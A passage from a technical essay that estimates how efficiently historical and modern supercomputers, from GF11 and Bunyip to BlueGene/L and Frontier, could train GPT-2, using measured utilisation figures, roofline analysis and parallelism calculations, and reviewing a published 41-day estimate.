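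The 54% also depends on how rarely the program updated the weights. It updated them once per pass through 12,022 examples, or about 34 examples per processor. On 512 processors, the program ran at 1,231 million connections per second, although faulty hardware made the results wrong. Witbrock and Zagha estimated that updating after one example per processor would have reduced the speed to about 180 million. The share of peak would have fallen from 51% to 7%. At 7% of peak, BlueGene/L would take about 14 months to train GPT-2.

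Updating the weights less often can also make a network learn more slowly. NETTALK could learn its task in ten passes if the program updated the weights after every example, and Witbrock and Zagha thought that ten large updates were unlikely to do as well. The infrequent updates that made GF11 fast may therefore have meant that training needed extra passes. Their timings also leave out loading the training data, because the disk system wasn't working yet.

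### Two speeds for the Connection Machine

The Connection Machine CM-2 had up to 65,536 very simple processors, with one floating-point unit for every 32 of them. Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues worked at Thinking Machines, which made the machine. In *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, they describe training a network on 4,096 processors and calculate that the full machine would process 40 million connections per second.

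Half of that network's connections started at its input, so training took an average of five FLOP per connection and ran at 200 MFLOP/s. The team also reported a speed of 180 million connections per second, but this covers only the forward pass. Using it as the training speed would give a figure 4.5 times too high.

The paper doesn't give the machine's peak FLOP/s, so we can't calculate from it what share of peak the machine achieved. The share was probably low, because each of the 2,048 floating-point units would have done about 98,000 FLOP/s, while each processor in GF11 did 10.7 million. Communication doesn't explain such a large gap, since the team estimated that it took only about a third of the time.

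The software probably explains more. Witbrock and Zagha mention another CM-2 program, by Alexander Singer, and estimate its speed at 400 to 650 million connections per second, though they caution that Singer measured speed differently. Even so, the CM-2 seems to have been capable of training at least ten times as fast as the 1989 paper suggests. A low published speed for an old machine may therefore reflect an early program rather than a limit of the hardware.

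### Bunyip, a cluster of ordinary PCs

Bunyip was a cluster of 98 PCs at the Australian National University, each with two 550 MHz Pentium III processors. Aberdeen, Baxter and Edwards used it to train a network to recognise 3,203 printed Japanese characters, as they describe in *92¢ /MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (2019). The paper went online in 2019, but the work dates from 2000, when it won a Gordon Bell Prize for performance relative to price.

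The Pentium III had instructions that operated on four 32-bit numbers at once. At four FLOP per cycle, the peak is:

196 processors × 0.55 billion cycles per second × 4 FLOP per cycle = 431 GFLOP/s

Training ran at 163.3 GFLOP/s, or 38% of peak, for four hours with no other users on the machine. A run of almost 57 hours, with other programs also running, averaged 152 GFLOP/s, or 35% of peak. The team counted only the arithmetic that the network required, so these figures are comparable to modern MFU.

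Most of the gap between peak and achieved performance arose inside the processors. The team wrote its own matrix multiplication routine, Emmerald, which reached at most 1,090 MFLOP/s on one processor, half of the processor's peak, and 940 MFLOP/s on the largest matrices tested. During the four-hour training run, each processor averaged 833 MFLOP/s, so communication and everything else reduced performance comparatively little.

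Emmerald calculated five results at a time and kept the running totals in registers, the processor's fastest storage. It copied part of one matrix into the cache in the order the processor would read it, and began loading numbers from the other matrix before it needed them. On a 450 MHz Pentium III, it was on average about twice as fast as ATLAS, a well-known free library that didn't use the four-number instructions, and up to 29 times as fast as a simple program with three nested loops. A team that couldn't write such a routine might have trained at well under 20% of peak on the same hardware.

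With 64-bit numbers and ATLAS, training ran at 70 GFLOP/s. The paper prints this as "70 MFlops/s", which must be a mistake, because the cluster's cost of $150,913 and the stated price of $2.16 per MFLOP/s imply a speed of about 70,000 MFLOP/s. If the processor's 64-bit peak was one FLOP per cycle, 70 GFLOP/s was 65% of peak, a larger share than the 32-bit program achieved. The 64-bit program still trained less than half as fast.

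The network between the PCs was slow, with three ordinary 100 Mb/s Ethernet cards in each PC. Before every update, the processors had to add up their corrections to the network's 1.73 million parameters. Each processor's corrections took up 6.6 MB, and a standard communication library needed 8.5 seconds to add up all of them. The team wrote a routine that suited the cluster's wiring and took 4.9 seconds:

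1. The two processors in each PC added their corrections together through shared memory.
2. The PCs formed four groups. Those in two of the groups sent their sums to partners in the other two, all at the same time.
3. The remaining PCs worked in sets of four. Three sent their sums to the fourth, which received them through its three cards simultaneously.
4. The last 12 PCs combined their sums on the server.

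The faster routine improved peak training speed by only about 1%, because communication already took little of the time. Each update used millions of examples, and the processors worked for several minutes between updates. The four-hour test had about 48,000 examples per processor. Aberdeen and colleagues say performance drops significantly with less data per processor.

Their figures suggest how far utilisation could drop. One example takes about 10 million FLOP, so a processor could work through eight examples in 0.1 seconds. If it then had to wait 4.9 seconds for the corrections, it would spend only 2% of its time computing, and utilisation would be below 1%. Eight examples per processor matches the eight tokens per chip that GPT-2 would have on the full BlueGene/L, but BlueGene/L's network was much faster. The 185 MB/s measured between neighbouring chips is about 15 times the speed of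 one of Bunyip's cards.

### Speech recognition on Blue Gene/Q

IBM researchers trained speech recognition networks on Blue Gene/Q, which came two generations after BlueGene/L. Sainath, Chung and colleagues reported training up to 11 times as fast as on a single graphics processor, with fewer misrecognised words (*Parallel deep neural network training for LVCSR tasks using blue gene/Q*, 2014). Chung, Sainath and colleagues found that speed grew in proportion to the number of processes up to 4,096, with no loss of accuracy (*Parallel Deep Neural Network Training for Big Data on Blue Gene/Q*, 2014).

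These results can't be converted into a share of peak performance. The graphics processor used ordinary gradient descent, which makes many small updates, while Blue Gene/Q used a "Hessian-free" method, which also accounts for the curvature of the error function. The two methods need different amounts of arithmetic to reach the same accuracy, so a run that took one-eleventh of the time didn't necessarily achieve 11 times as many FLOP/s. The results do show that a Blue Gene machine could divide the training of one network among thousands of processes. IBM's researchers chose the method to suit the machine, and a team training GPT-2 on BlueGene/L might have had to do the same.

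A BlueGene/L chip also wouldn't necessarily have been less efficient than its successor. According to IBM (2012), a Blue Gene/Q chip has a peak of 204.8 GFLOP/s, 37 times that of a BlueGene/L chip, but its sustained speed is only 20 times as high. On the programs IBM had in mind, the older chip therefore achieved almost twice as large a share of its peak as the newer one.

This difference does not appear in LINPACK results. BlueGene/L reached 76% of peak on LINPACK, and Sequoia, the largest Blue Gene/Q, reached 81%. For Blue Gene/P, the generation between them, ALCF, the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, lists its machine at 0.45 PFLOP/s against a peak of 0.56, or 80%.

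### Cori and the limits of adding processors

Cori, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had 9,688 nodes, each with one 68-core Intel processor and no accelerator. Like BlueGene/L, it did all its computing on thousands of identical processors. *Deep Learning at 15PF* (Kurth, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used about 9,600 of the nodes to train two networks on images. One located extreme weather in climate simulations, and the other looked for signs of new particles in simulated collisions.

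The machine's 32-bit peak is 59 PFLOP/s (9,688 nodes × 68 cores × 1.4 GHz × 64 FLOP per cycle). The 15 PFLOP/s in the paper's title is the speed of the climate network's fastest update. Over ten updates, including the time to save a copy of the network, training averaged 13.27 PFLOP/s, or 22% of peak. The physics network averaged 11.41 PFLOP/s, or 19%. The processors slowed to 1.2 GHz under sustained vector work, and the two averages are 26% and 23% of the peak at that clock rate.

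A single node reached 34% of its peak performance when training the climate network and 31% when training the physics network. Layers with many input channels ran almost three times as fast as the first layers, which had few. Loading images took 13% of the time for the climate network, and updating the parameters took 12.5% for the physics network. Going from one node to 9,600 reduced the speed per node by about a third.

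Kurth and colleagues tested larger numbers of nodes while keeping the amount of data per update the same. With 2,048 images per update and all nodes working in step, training the physics network stopped getting faster at 256 nodes and was slightly slower at 1,024 than at 256. As nodes were added, each had less work to do between exchanges of corrections, but the number of exchanges stayed the same.

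Small batches also slowed the arithmetic itself. Kurth and colleagues cite a benchmark in which some matrix operations reached 75–80% of peak with large batches but only 20–30% with batches of 4 to 16. A BlueGene/L chip might lose less because its memory is relatively fast.

To use the whole machine, the team divided it into eight or nine groups. The nodes within a group worked in step, but each group sent its corrections to a shared copy of the network without waiting for the others. The corrections could be slightly out of date when they arrived, so training might need more updates. In a test on 1,024 nodes, the best run with separate groups still reached the target error 1.66 times as fast as the best run in which all nodes worked in step. For training GPT-2 this way, the figure of 10²¹ FLOP might be too high or too low, and the resulting model might have differed from OpenAI's.

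Short delays affected the physics network more than the climate network. An average layer of the physics network took about 12 milliseconds, after which the nodes had to communicate, so even a small delay at one node slowed training significantly. A layer of the climate network took over 300 milliseconds. GPT-2 on BlueGene/L would be more like the climate network. The chips were so slow that an update would take 44 seconds at 30% utilisation, or almost a second for each of the 48 layers.

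Speeds on Cori could also vary by up to 30% from one run to the next. Kurth and colleagues reported only runs in which no node failed completely, so their figure of 19–22% doesn't account for availability. They note that one failure can stop a run in which all nodes work in step.

### Language models on Frontier, Perlmutter and Alps

Researchers have since trained transformers on supercomputers built mainly for science. Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, tested a training program called AxoNN on Perlmutter (another machine at Berkeley), Frontier, and Alps in Switzerland. Each of Frontier's AMD accelerators has two dies, which programs treat as separate chips, so the table counts dies for that machine.

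| Machine | Parameters in billions | Chips or dies | Reported share of 16-bit peak | Share without the repeated forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter | 40 | 4,096 | 49% | 36% |
| Frontier | 5 | 512 | 41% | 31% |
| Frontier | 80 | 8,192 | 36% | 27% |
| Frontier | 320 | 32,768 | 22% | 17% |
| Alps | 10 | 1,024 | 31% | 23% |
| Alps | 60 | 6,144 | 23% | 18% |

The last column is three quarters of the reported share because AxoNN repeats the forward pass, and Singh and colleagues appear to have counted the repeated arithmetic. Their estimate of training time supports this. They calculated that a model with 80 billion parameters would need 25.5 days on 8,192 dies to process two trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is 436 PFLOP/s, or 28% of peak, compared with their reported speed of 571 PFLOP/s.

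The largest Frontier run is the closest of these to GPT-2 on BlueGene/L in number of processors. At the same useful share, 17%, training GPT-2 on BlueGene/L would take 191 days. Each Frontier die had about 512 tokens per update, whereas a BlueGene/L chip would have eight. Efficiency on Frontier held up well to 8,192 dies, then fell as communication took more of the time. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) notes that Frontier's network bandwidth is limited compared with that of machines designed for AI.

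Part of the loss on Frontier occurs within individual dies, not in the network. A single die multiplying large matrices reached only 65% of its advertised peak, compared with 90% for the A100 chips in Perlmutter. One of the multiplications in the 320-billion-parameter model ran at 6% of peak because of the order in which the program read one of the matrices. Singh and colleagues made the program time three versions of each multiplication and keep the fastest, which cut the computing time per update from 30 seconds to 13.

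Other teams found that results on Frontier depended heavily on software. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes two changes to the way a program divides a model among dies. One raised the speed by up to 40.5%, and the other by up to another 70.7%. The hardware was the same throughout, and the tests used at most 384 dies.

LINPACK efficiency is a poor guide to these shares. Frontier reaches 66% of its 64-bit peak on LINPACK, but its useful share in training ranged from 17% to 31% of the 16-bit peak, depending on the model and the number of dies. That is a quarter to a half of the LINPACK efficiency, which matches Bell's rule of thumb for scientific programs. The match may be a coincidence, since the LINPACK and training percentages refer to different peaks. Applying the same ratio to BlueGene/L's 76% gives a utilisation of about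 19–36% and a training time of 88 to 166 days.

Frontier and Alps both achieved more FLOP/s in training than on LINPACK, a gain that BlueGene/L could not have had. Even in the 320-billion-parameter run, each Frontier die did about 32 TFLOP/s of useful training work, compared with 18 TFLOP/s on LINPACK. *Apertus* (2025) reports that Alps has 10,752 chips and achieved 434 PFLOP/s on LINPACK, or about 40 TFLOP/s per chip. In Singh and colleagues' largest run on Alps, each chip trained at about 174 TFLOP/s.

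Most of these speeds come from short tests. Singh and colleagues timed ten updates and averaged the last eight, so their figures don't account for breakdowns over several weeks. But general-purpose supercomputers can complete long runs. A Swiss team, for example, trained the *Apertus* collection of language models on Alps.

### Splitting a model among many chips

In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) tested how well a machine performs when many processors share one copy of a network, which the runs on GF11, Bunyip and Cori did not test. They reached 36% of peak with each copy of a 175-billion-parameter model spread over 64 dies, and 32% with each copy of a trillion-parameter model spread over 512. These figures probably include a repeated forward pass too, in which case the useful shares were about 27% and 24%.

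The team combined two ways of splitting a model. In tensor parallelism, several dies each hold part of every layer and combine their results after each layer. Dash and colleagues limited this to groups of at most eight dies in the same server, because the links between servers were much slower. In pipeline parallelism, each group of dies holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. At the start of an update, the groups with later layers are idle until the first results reach them. The program therefore divides the data into many small portions, so that all the groups are busy most of the time.

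Finding a good combination of settings required an automated search. Many runs in the search ran out of memory, and the number of passages a die processed at once affected speed the most. A BlueGene/L team would have needed a similar search, with less memory per chip and no existing program to start from.

Dash and colleagues also had far more data for each copy of the model. Each copy of their 175-billion-parameter model processed 640 passages per update, enough to keep a pipeline of 16 groups busy. With 64 BlueGene/L chips sharing each copy of GPT-2, a copy would get only half a passage per update. A pipeline would then leave most chips idle, so the team would have had to rely mainly on splitting individual layers, which requires chips to exchange messages at every layer.

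## Modelling a training run on an old machine

Training GPT-2 on the full BlueGene/L would give each processor fewer tokens than in any measured training run. Instead of relying on those runs, one can calculate how long the arithmetic and data transfers of one update would take, using the measured speeds of the machine's parts. This gives 35–60% of theoretical peak for a sensible way of dividing up the work and 5% for a bad one.

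### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple model in which either arithmetic or memory limits a program's speed:

**highest possible speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte)**

FLOP per byte is how much arithmetic the program does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. On a graph of speed against FLOP per byte, the memory limit is a sloping line and the arithmetic limit is a flat one, so together they look like a roof. They meet where the program's FLOP per byte equals the machine balance, which is the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Below that point, a faster arithmetic unit would not speed up the program.

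Williams and colleagues compare two AMD processors that fit the same socket and use the same memory. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak speed, so its machine balance rose from about 1 FLOP per byte to 4.4. A program that did 1 FLOP per byte ran no faster on it.

The same calculation works for a network, using the bytes a chip receives from other chips instead of the bytes it receives from memory. The table compares a BlueGene/L chip with Nvidia's H100 and with the GTX 580, the gaming card on which researchers trained the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012. The BlueGene/L bandwidths are measurements from HPC Challenge. The GTX 580 figures and the H100's network speed come from Erdil and Besiroglu. The other H100 figures come from *All About Rooflines*, part of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers.

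| Chip | Peak in GFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth in GB/s | FLOP per byte from memory | Network bandwidth in GB/s, one way | FLOP per byte from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L | 5.6 | 2.44 | 2.3 | 0.158 | 35 |
| GTX 580 (FP32) | 1,581 | 192 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 3,200 |
| H100 (BF16) | 989,000 | 3,350 | 295 | 50 | 20,000 |

To stay busy, an H100 has to do about 130 times as much arithmetic per byte from memory as a BlueGene/L chip. The real gap is probably wider, because this comparison uses the H100's specified bandwidth but BlueGene/L's measured bandwidth. With its specified bandwidth of 5.5 GB/s, BlueGene/L's balance would be 1.0 operations per byte.

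A chip does two FLOP per token with each parameter it fetches from memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, a BlueGene/L chip would need to process about five tokens at a time in FP32, while an H100 needs about 300 in BF16. As *KernelSight-LM* (2026) points out, memory can limit an operation on one chip while arithmetic limits the same operation on another.

This is a reason not to apply modern utilisation figures unchanged to machines from 2005. But the roofline is only an upper limit, and it assumes well-written software. On the older AMD processor, a program that used no parallel instructions and did not balance additions with multiplications could reach at most an eighth of peak, however fast the memory was.

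### Little memory and few tokens

BlueGene/L's main difficulty was that each chip had only 512 MB of memory. Suppose the team used Adam, a common training method that keeps two running averages for every parameter. In FP32, each parameter needs 16 bytes: four for its value, four for its gradient (the correction that the backward pass calculates) and eight for the averages. GPT-2 would need 24.7 GB, so at least 49 chips would have to share each copy of the model.

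BlueGene/L's chips were so slow that eight tokens per chip would keep each one busy for 13 seconds at its peak, whereas the 2,000 tokens per H100 in the Llama 3.1 run would take less than five seconds. Whether BlueGene/L could train efficiently depends on how much data each chip would have to receive in those 13 seconds, and that depends on how the team divided the work.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide a training run among processors. One, expert parallelism, applies only to mixture-of-experts models, so it can't be used for GPT-2.

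GF11 and Bunyip used data parallelism, in which each processor has its own copy of the network. On BlueGene/L, each copy would belong to a group of chips, and the groups would add up their gradients once per update in an operation called an all-reduce. Each participant receives about two numbers for every number in the summed gradient, because partial sums first travel from chip to chip until one chip has the total, and then the total travels to all the others.

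A variant called fully sharded data parallelism gets around the memory limit. Each chip stores only a small slice of the model and collects the rest from other chips, one layer at a time, just before it needs it. This would be slow on BlueGene/L, because every chip would receive the equivalent of three full copies of the parameters per update, or 18.5 GB, which takes 117 seconds over one network link. Communication would take as long as arithmetic at about 70 tokens per chip, and much longer than arithmetic at the eight tokens per chip assumed here. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* gives a much higher threshold for a Google TPU v5p, 2,550 tokens per chip using one direction of its network grid or 850 using all three.

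Pipeline parallelism, which Dash and colleagues used on Frontier, gives each stage a few consecutive layers and leaves some stages idle at the start and end of every update. With S stages and m portions of data, the idle share in a simple schedule is:

**idle share = (S − 1) / (S − 1 + m)**

If 128 chips share each copy of GPT-2, there are 512 groups, and each gets one passage per update. With only one portion (m = 1), even two stages would each be idle half the time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a newer schedule that eliminates the idle time, but it needs at least 2S − 1 portions for S stages, or three for two stages.

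That leaves tensor parallelism, in which each chip holds a slice of every matrix. It requires the most frequent communication of the four methods, but it works with a single passage.

### One update, step by step

The calculation below combines data and tensor parallelism, with 512 groups of 128 chips.

1. Each chip stores 1/128 of the parameters, gradients and running averages, or 193 MB. Its share of the intermediate results for the backward pass takes up about 130 MB more, so everything fits in 512 MB. With groups of 64, the total would be about 515 MB, which leaves no room for the program.
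2. The arithmetic comes to 6 × 1.542 billion parameters × 524,288 tokens = 4.85 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. At BlueGene/L's LINPACK speed of 280.6 TFLOP/s, this takes 17.3 seconds.
3. The chips in a group have to combine their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, or 192 times for 48 layers. Each time, the results are 1,024 lists of 1,600 numbers, or 6.55 MB. Every chip receives almost twice that amount, so the total is 2.5 GB. Over one link at 0.158 GB/s, this takes 15.8 seconds.
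4. Each chip then combines its gradients with those of the matching chips in the other 511 groups. It holds 12 million parameters, so it receives 96 MB, which takes 0.6 seconds.

If the chips never compute and communicate at the same time, the update takes 33.7 seconds. The arithmetic alone would take 13.2 seconds at theoretical peak, so utilisation is 39%. A run of 10²¹ FLOP needs about 206,000 updates, which would take 80 days.

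Memory limits and message start-up times could change this result, but probably not by much. Even with the matrices sliced so finely, the feedforward slices do about 23 FLOP per byte, ten times what a BlueGene/L chip needs. (The same slices would limit an H100 to about 16% of its peak.) An all-reduce around a ring of 128 chips takes 254 steps, so at 6 microseconds per step, start-up times would add 0.3 seconds over the 192 all-reduces.

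The estimate of 0.6 seconds for exchanging gradients is probably too low. If each group occupies a compact block of the machine, the matching chips in neighbouring groups are between two and eight links apart, and their messages share those links. The exchange might then take about 1.4 seconds. The team could overlap most of this time with computation, because the chips can send one layer's gradients while they work on the next layer.

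A more serious omission is that the backward pass needs each layer's full input again. How To Scale Your Model notes that a chip can keep these inputs from the forward pass to avoid collecting them twice. On BlueGene/L they would need 629 MB per chip, more than the chip's entire memory, so the chips would have to send them again. This adds 0.6 GB of traffic and 4 seconds, and lowers utilisation to 35%.

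The 17.3 seconds for arithmetic is also a rough figure. LINPACK speed already includes some time lost to communication, which raises the estimate slightly. But the estimate leaves out the slow steps that aren't matrix multiplication and assumes that the work divides evenly among the chips, both of which lower it. For example, GPT-2's largest version splits attention into 25 heads, which don't divide evenly among 128 chips.

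### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes one thing in the worked example. The times assume that the machine never fails.

| Assumption | Seconds per update | Share of peak | Days for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication fully hidden behind arithmetic | 17 | 76% | 41 |
| Four network links instead of one | 22 | 60% | 53 |
| Matrices cut into a grid instead of strips | 23 | 57% | 55 |
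| One core computes while the other handles messages | 32 | 41% | 76 |
| Worked example | 34 | 39% | 80 |
| Layer inputs sent again for the backward pass | 38 | 35% | 90 |
| Fully sharded data parallelism, no tensor parallelism | 134 | 10% | 321 |
| Each group's chips scattered across the machine | 251 | 5% | 599 |

*How To Scale Your Model* uses an estimate like the one in the top row as a lower limit on time, and the sum of arithmetic and communication times as an upper limit. The upper limit is at most twice the lower. Modern chips often come close to the lower limit, but BlueGene/L would have struggled to. Adiga, Blumrich and colleagues explain in *Blue Gene/L torus interconnection network*, IBM's description of the main network, that the processor cores themselves copied data to and from the network, through the same registers they used for floating-point arithmetic. Sending data therefore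 took time away from computing.

A team could have used one core on each chip to handle messages and the other to do all the arithmetic, at the 2.31 GFLOP/s that HPC Challenge measured for matrix multiplication. Even if all communication happened during the arithmetic, an update would take 32 seconds, which is hardly faster than using both cores and alternating between computing and communicating.

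Using more links at once looks more promising. BlueGene/L's chips formed a three-dimensional grid, and each chip had six links, one to each of its nearest neighbours, that each carried 175 MB/s in each direction. Adiga and colleagues calculate from tests on a 512-chip prototype that the chips could broadcast data across a plane of the grid at 585 MB/s by using four links at once. At that speed, the 2.5 GB would take 4.3 seconds instead of 15.8. But the tests used low-level software instead of the standard communication library. With the library, the chips reached only 185 MB/s in the HPC Challenge benchmark when every chip sent data to the next. A team would have had to write its own communication routines to get near 60% utilisation.

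BlueGene/L had a separate tree-shaped network for adding up numbers from different chips. *Implementing MPI on the BlueGene/L Supercomputing* (2004) gives its latency as 2.5 microseconds for all 65,536 chips, and IBM's *The Evolution of the Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (2005) gives a link speed equivalent to 350 MB/s. The machine assigned chips to programs in units of 512, so groups of 128 could not have used the tree separately. If they could have, combining the partial results would have taken under four seconds. Groups of 512 would each handle four passages, and the same exchange would take about 14 seconds, only slightly less than over one ordinary link.

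Another option is to cut each matrix into a grid of 16 by 8 blocks instead of 128 strips. Each chip then needs only part of the input and contributes to only part of the output. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives about a third as much traffic for GPT-2's feedforward matrices. The 57% utilisation in the table assumes the same saving for the attention matrices. Combining this layout with four links would raise utilisation to 68%.

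The last row shows how much training time depends on the placement of each group's chips. The 128 chips of a group could occupy an 8 × 8 × 2 block, where they can form a ring with direct links between neighbours. If the software assigned chips at random, messages from different groups would have to share the same links, and HPC Challenge measured only 11 MB/s between random partners. Training would then take 20 months instead of less than three.

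### Why utilisation falls as clusters grow

When a job is cut into smaller pieces, the arithmetic in each piece shrinks faster than the data, as it does when LINPACK is run on a smaller problem. Multiplying two square matrices of width d takes 2d³ FLOP and moves 3d² numbers, so halving the width doubles the data needed for each FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 using 8-bit numbers needs matrices about 896 wide to balance arithmetic and memory. For a BlueGene/L chip using FP32, a width of 14 would be enough.

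The network has the same problem. Doubling the number of chips doubles the cluster's total bandwidth, but for a fixed model and batch size, it reduces each chip's arithmetic more than its communication. Once bandwidth is the limit, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. By the cube-root rule, eight times as many chips would halve utilisation but still train the model four times as fast.

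Latency, the delay before a message arrives, sets a firmer limit. A model's layers and its updates both have to run in order, and adding chips shortens neither sequence. Once latency is the limit, a larger cluster saves no time. Training GPT-2 on BlueGene/L would be far from this limit. With all-reduces around a ring of 128 chips, message delays would add up to about 17 hours over the whole run.

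Processing more tokens per update gives each chip more work to do between exchanges of data. Larger batches also make the gradients more accurate, but beyond the critical batch size, the extra accuracy helps the model learn very little. A BlueGene/L team that used a much larger batch to make pipelines practical might therefore have needed more than 10²¹ FLOP to train the same model.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints to estimate the largest run that current hardware could complete in three months. They found that utilisation starts to fall significantly at about 10²⁸ FLOP and that latency makes runs above about 10³¹ FLOP infeasible. These estimates are rough. The latency limit depends on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so doubling the batch size raises it fourfold. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports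 that increasing batch size under a faster scaling rule would move this fall in utilisation from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Epoch AI found that the largest training run that can be done efficiently is smaller on H100s than on the older A100s, because memory and network speeds grew less than arithmetic speed. For the same reason, a machine with slow chips and a good network, like BlueGene/L, can use more chips efficiently.

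Measurements show that adding chips brings diminishing returns. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) tested up to 2,048 H100s and found that returns fell quickly even when they tuned how the work was divided among the chips.

### The largest training run possible in 2012

Erdil and Besiroglu built the same model into an interactive simulator. The user enters a chip's arithmetic speed, memory and latency, and the speed of the network within and between servers. The user also sets how batch size, training data and the number of layers grow with training compute. For each amount of training compute, the program looks for the most efficient combination of parallelism methods and reports the utilisation.

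To demonstrate it, they estimated the largest training run an AI lab could have completed in three months on GTX 580 cards with 3 GB of memory, whatever the cost. They required utilisation to stay above 80% of the highest sustained level. The result was 10²⁶ FLOP, which they describe as enough for a model as big as GPT-4. The best layout used 1,024 copies of the model, each split into 32 pipeline stages with 512 cards per stage, for a total of 16.8 million cards.

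At about $300 each, the cards would have cost around $5 billion. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this with about $400 million for the 20,000 A100s they believe trained GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reported that the older cards would have cost roughly ten times as much as modern hardware.

That comparison makes the old hardware look too expensive, because the two clusters do different amounts of work. At peak performance, 20,000 A100s would do only 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, and at 40% utilisation they would do about 2 × 10²⁵. A fifth of the GTX 580s could do the latter amount for about $1 billion, 2.5 times the cost of the A100s. The Decoder gives a range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4, so the ratio depends heavily on which end of that range is right.

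The published figures are also not quite consistent. At full peak, 16.8 million cards would do 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, so 10²⁶ FLOP is 48% of peak. The simulation assumed that a card could sustain 85% of its peak, and 80% of that is 68% of peak. Rounding may explain the gap between 48% and 68%, but the gap means that the number of cards is approximate.

Erdil and Besiroglu mark the 85% as speculative, along with the delays for sending a message and starting a matrix multiplication. They also assume that any two servers could exchange messages in 5 microseconds at a fixed bandwidth, in a cluster with 256 times as many chips as BlueGene/L. Nobody had built such a network by 2012. The $5 billion cost estimate excludes the network, the servers and the electricity.

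For the argument about hardware overhang, the simulation is better evidence about arithmetic and data movement than about what a lab could have done. It shows that slow chips with little memory can train a large model efficiently, given enough chips and a fast enough network. With a batch of 4 million tokens, which Epoch AI uses as a typical size, each card would have only a quarter of a token per update. That can still be enough work, because a larger model needs far more arithmetic per token.

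### What a calculation can establish

The BlueGene/L calculation shows that no physical limit prevented the machine from training GPT-2 in a few months. The model fits in memory, the memory can supply the arithmetic units with data, and the network can carry the messages in about the time the arithmetic takes. This is stronger evidence than a theoretical peak, which would be the same for a machine with no network. But the calculation can't show that a team in 2005 would have written a program that ran this fast.

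Some evidence supports calculating arithmetic and communication separately. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) found that a chip's utilisation during computation was about the same on one chip as in groups of 16 to 64, as long as its share of the model and the amount of data it processed at once didn't change. A test on one chip could therefore predict the computing time of a larger run. BlueGene/L's network was also predictable. In one test where every chip sent data to every other, IBM's simulator predicted 94% of the network's peak, and the prototype reached 96%. However, nobody has timed GPT-2's matrix slices on a BlueGene/L chip, which would be the most useful measurement to add.

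Software could change the result more than any of the hardware figures. If the program did its arithmetic at a third of LINPACK's speed and communicated as fast as in the worked example, an update would take 68 seconds, utilisation would be 19%, and the run would take 163 days. If the communication software were also poor, the time could approach that of the scattered groups.

Even experienced teams need a lot of tuning to get close to what the hardware allows. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the Apertus team ran into a "communication wall" of many small messages. After the team changed the model, the communication software and the network settings, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 4,096 chips was about 80% as efficient as on a small number of chips. Each chip processed about 723 tokens per second, or roughly 31% of its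 16-bit peak.

The calculation also leaves out failures. Epoch AI treats them as an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit, but they would still lengthen the run. If the machine were available 77% of the time, as in the Beam run, the 80 days in the worked example would become 104.

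## Published estimates, their errors and their revision

dynomight's figure of 41 days comes from a single division, so only two numbers in it can be wrong: BlueGene/L's speed and GPT-2's training compute. The choice between peak, LINPACK and training speed affects only the first. The second is probably the larger source of error, because people who repeated OpenAI's hardware figures seem to have confused single chips with the four-chip devices that Google rented out.

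### The two inputs behind 41 days

dynomight gives the training time as 3,564,000 seconds. Dividing 10²¹ FLOP by that time gives 280.6 TFLOP/s, which is exactly BlueGene/L's LINPACK result in the TOP500 list of November 2005. The post doesn't mention LINPACK, though. It calls this the speed the machine was "capable of", so a reader could easily mistake it for the theoretical peak. The Substack version carries no correction on this point. The one comment there that doubts the scenario is about data, and asks whether anybody could have collected 40 GB of suitable text in 2005.

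dynomight also writes that the machine was "later doubled again". It grew from 131,072 to 212,992 cores, and its LINPACK result rose to 478 TFLOP/s in 2007, or 1.7 times the 2005 figure. That would shorten the 41 days to 24, while a true doubling would give 21.

The training compute is a compromise between four figures:

| Basis | FLOP | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 256 TPU v3 chips for about two days | 8 × 10²⁰ | Internet users gave no evidence for it |
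| Parameters and size of the training text | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | Assumes a single pass over the text |
| A model of the same size from DeepMind's Gopher project | 2.5 × 10²¹ | Used 14 times as much text |
| Sevilla and colleagues' dataset of AI models | 2.5 × 10²¹ | dynomight couldn't find out how they calculated it |

dynomight concludes, "Let's call it 10²¹", which is close to the four estimates' geometric mean of 9.9 × 10²⁰. That mean weights the estimates equally, but they don't deserve equal weight. The second is a lower bound because GPT-2 made several passes over its text. The third is for a different model, and GPT-2 might have needed more or less.

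Whoever calculated the first figure, 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, may well have been counting TPU v3 cores rather than chips. At full peak, 256 chips would do 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in two days, so the figure implies a utilisation of 15%. Each chip has two cores, so if the 256 were cores, the utilisation would be 29%, close to the 30% that estimators often assume.

### Extending the method to larger models

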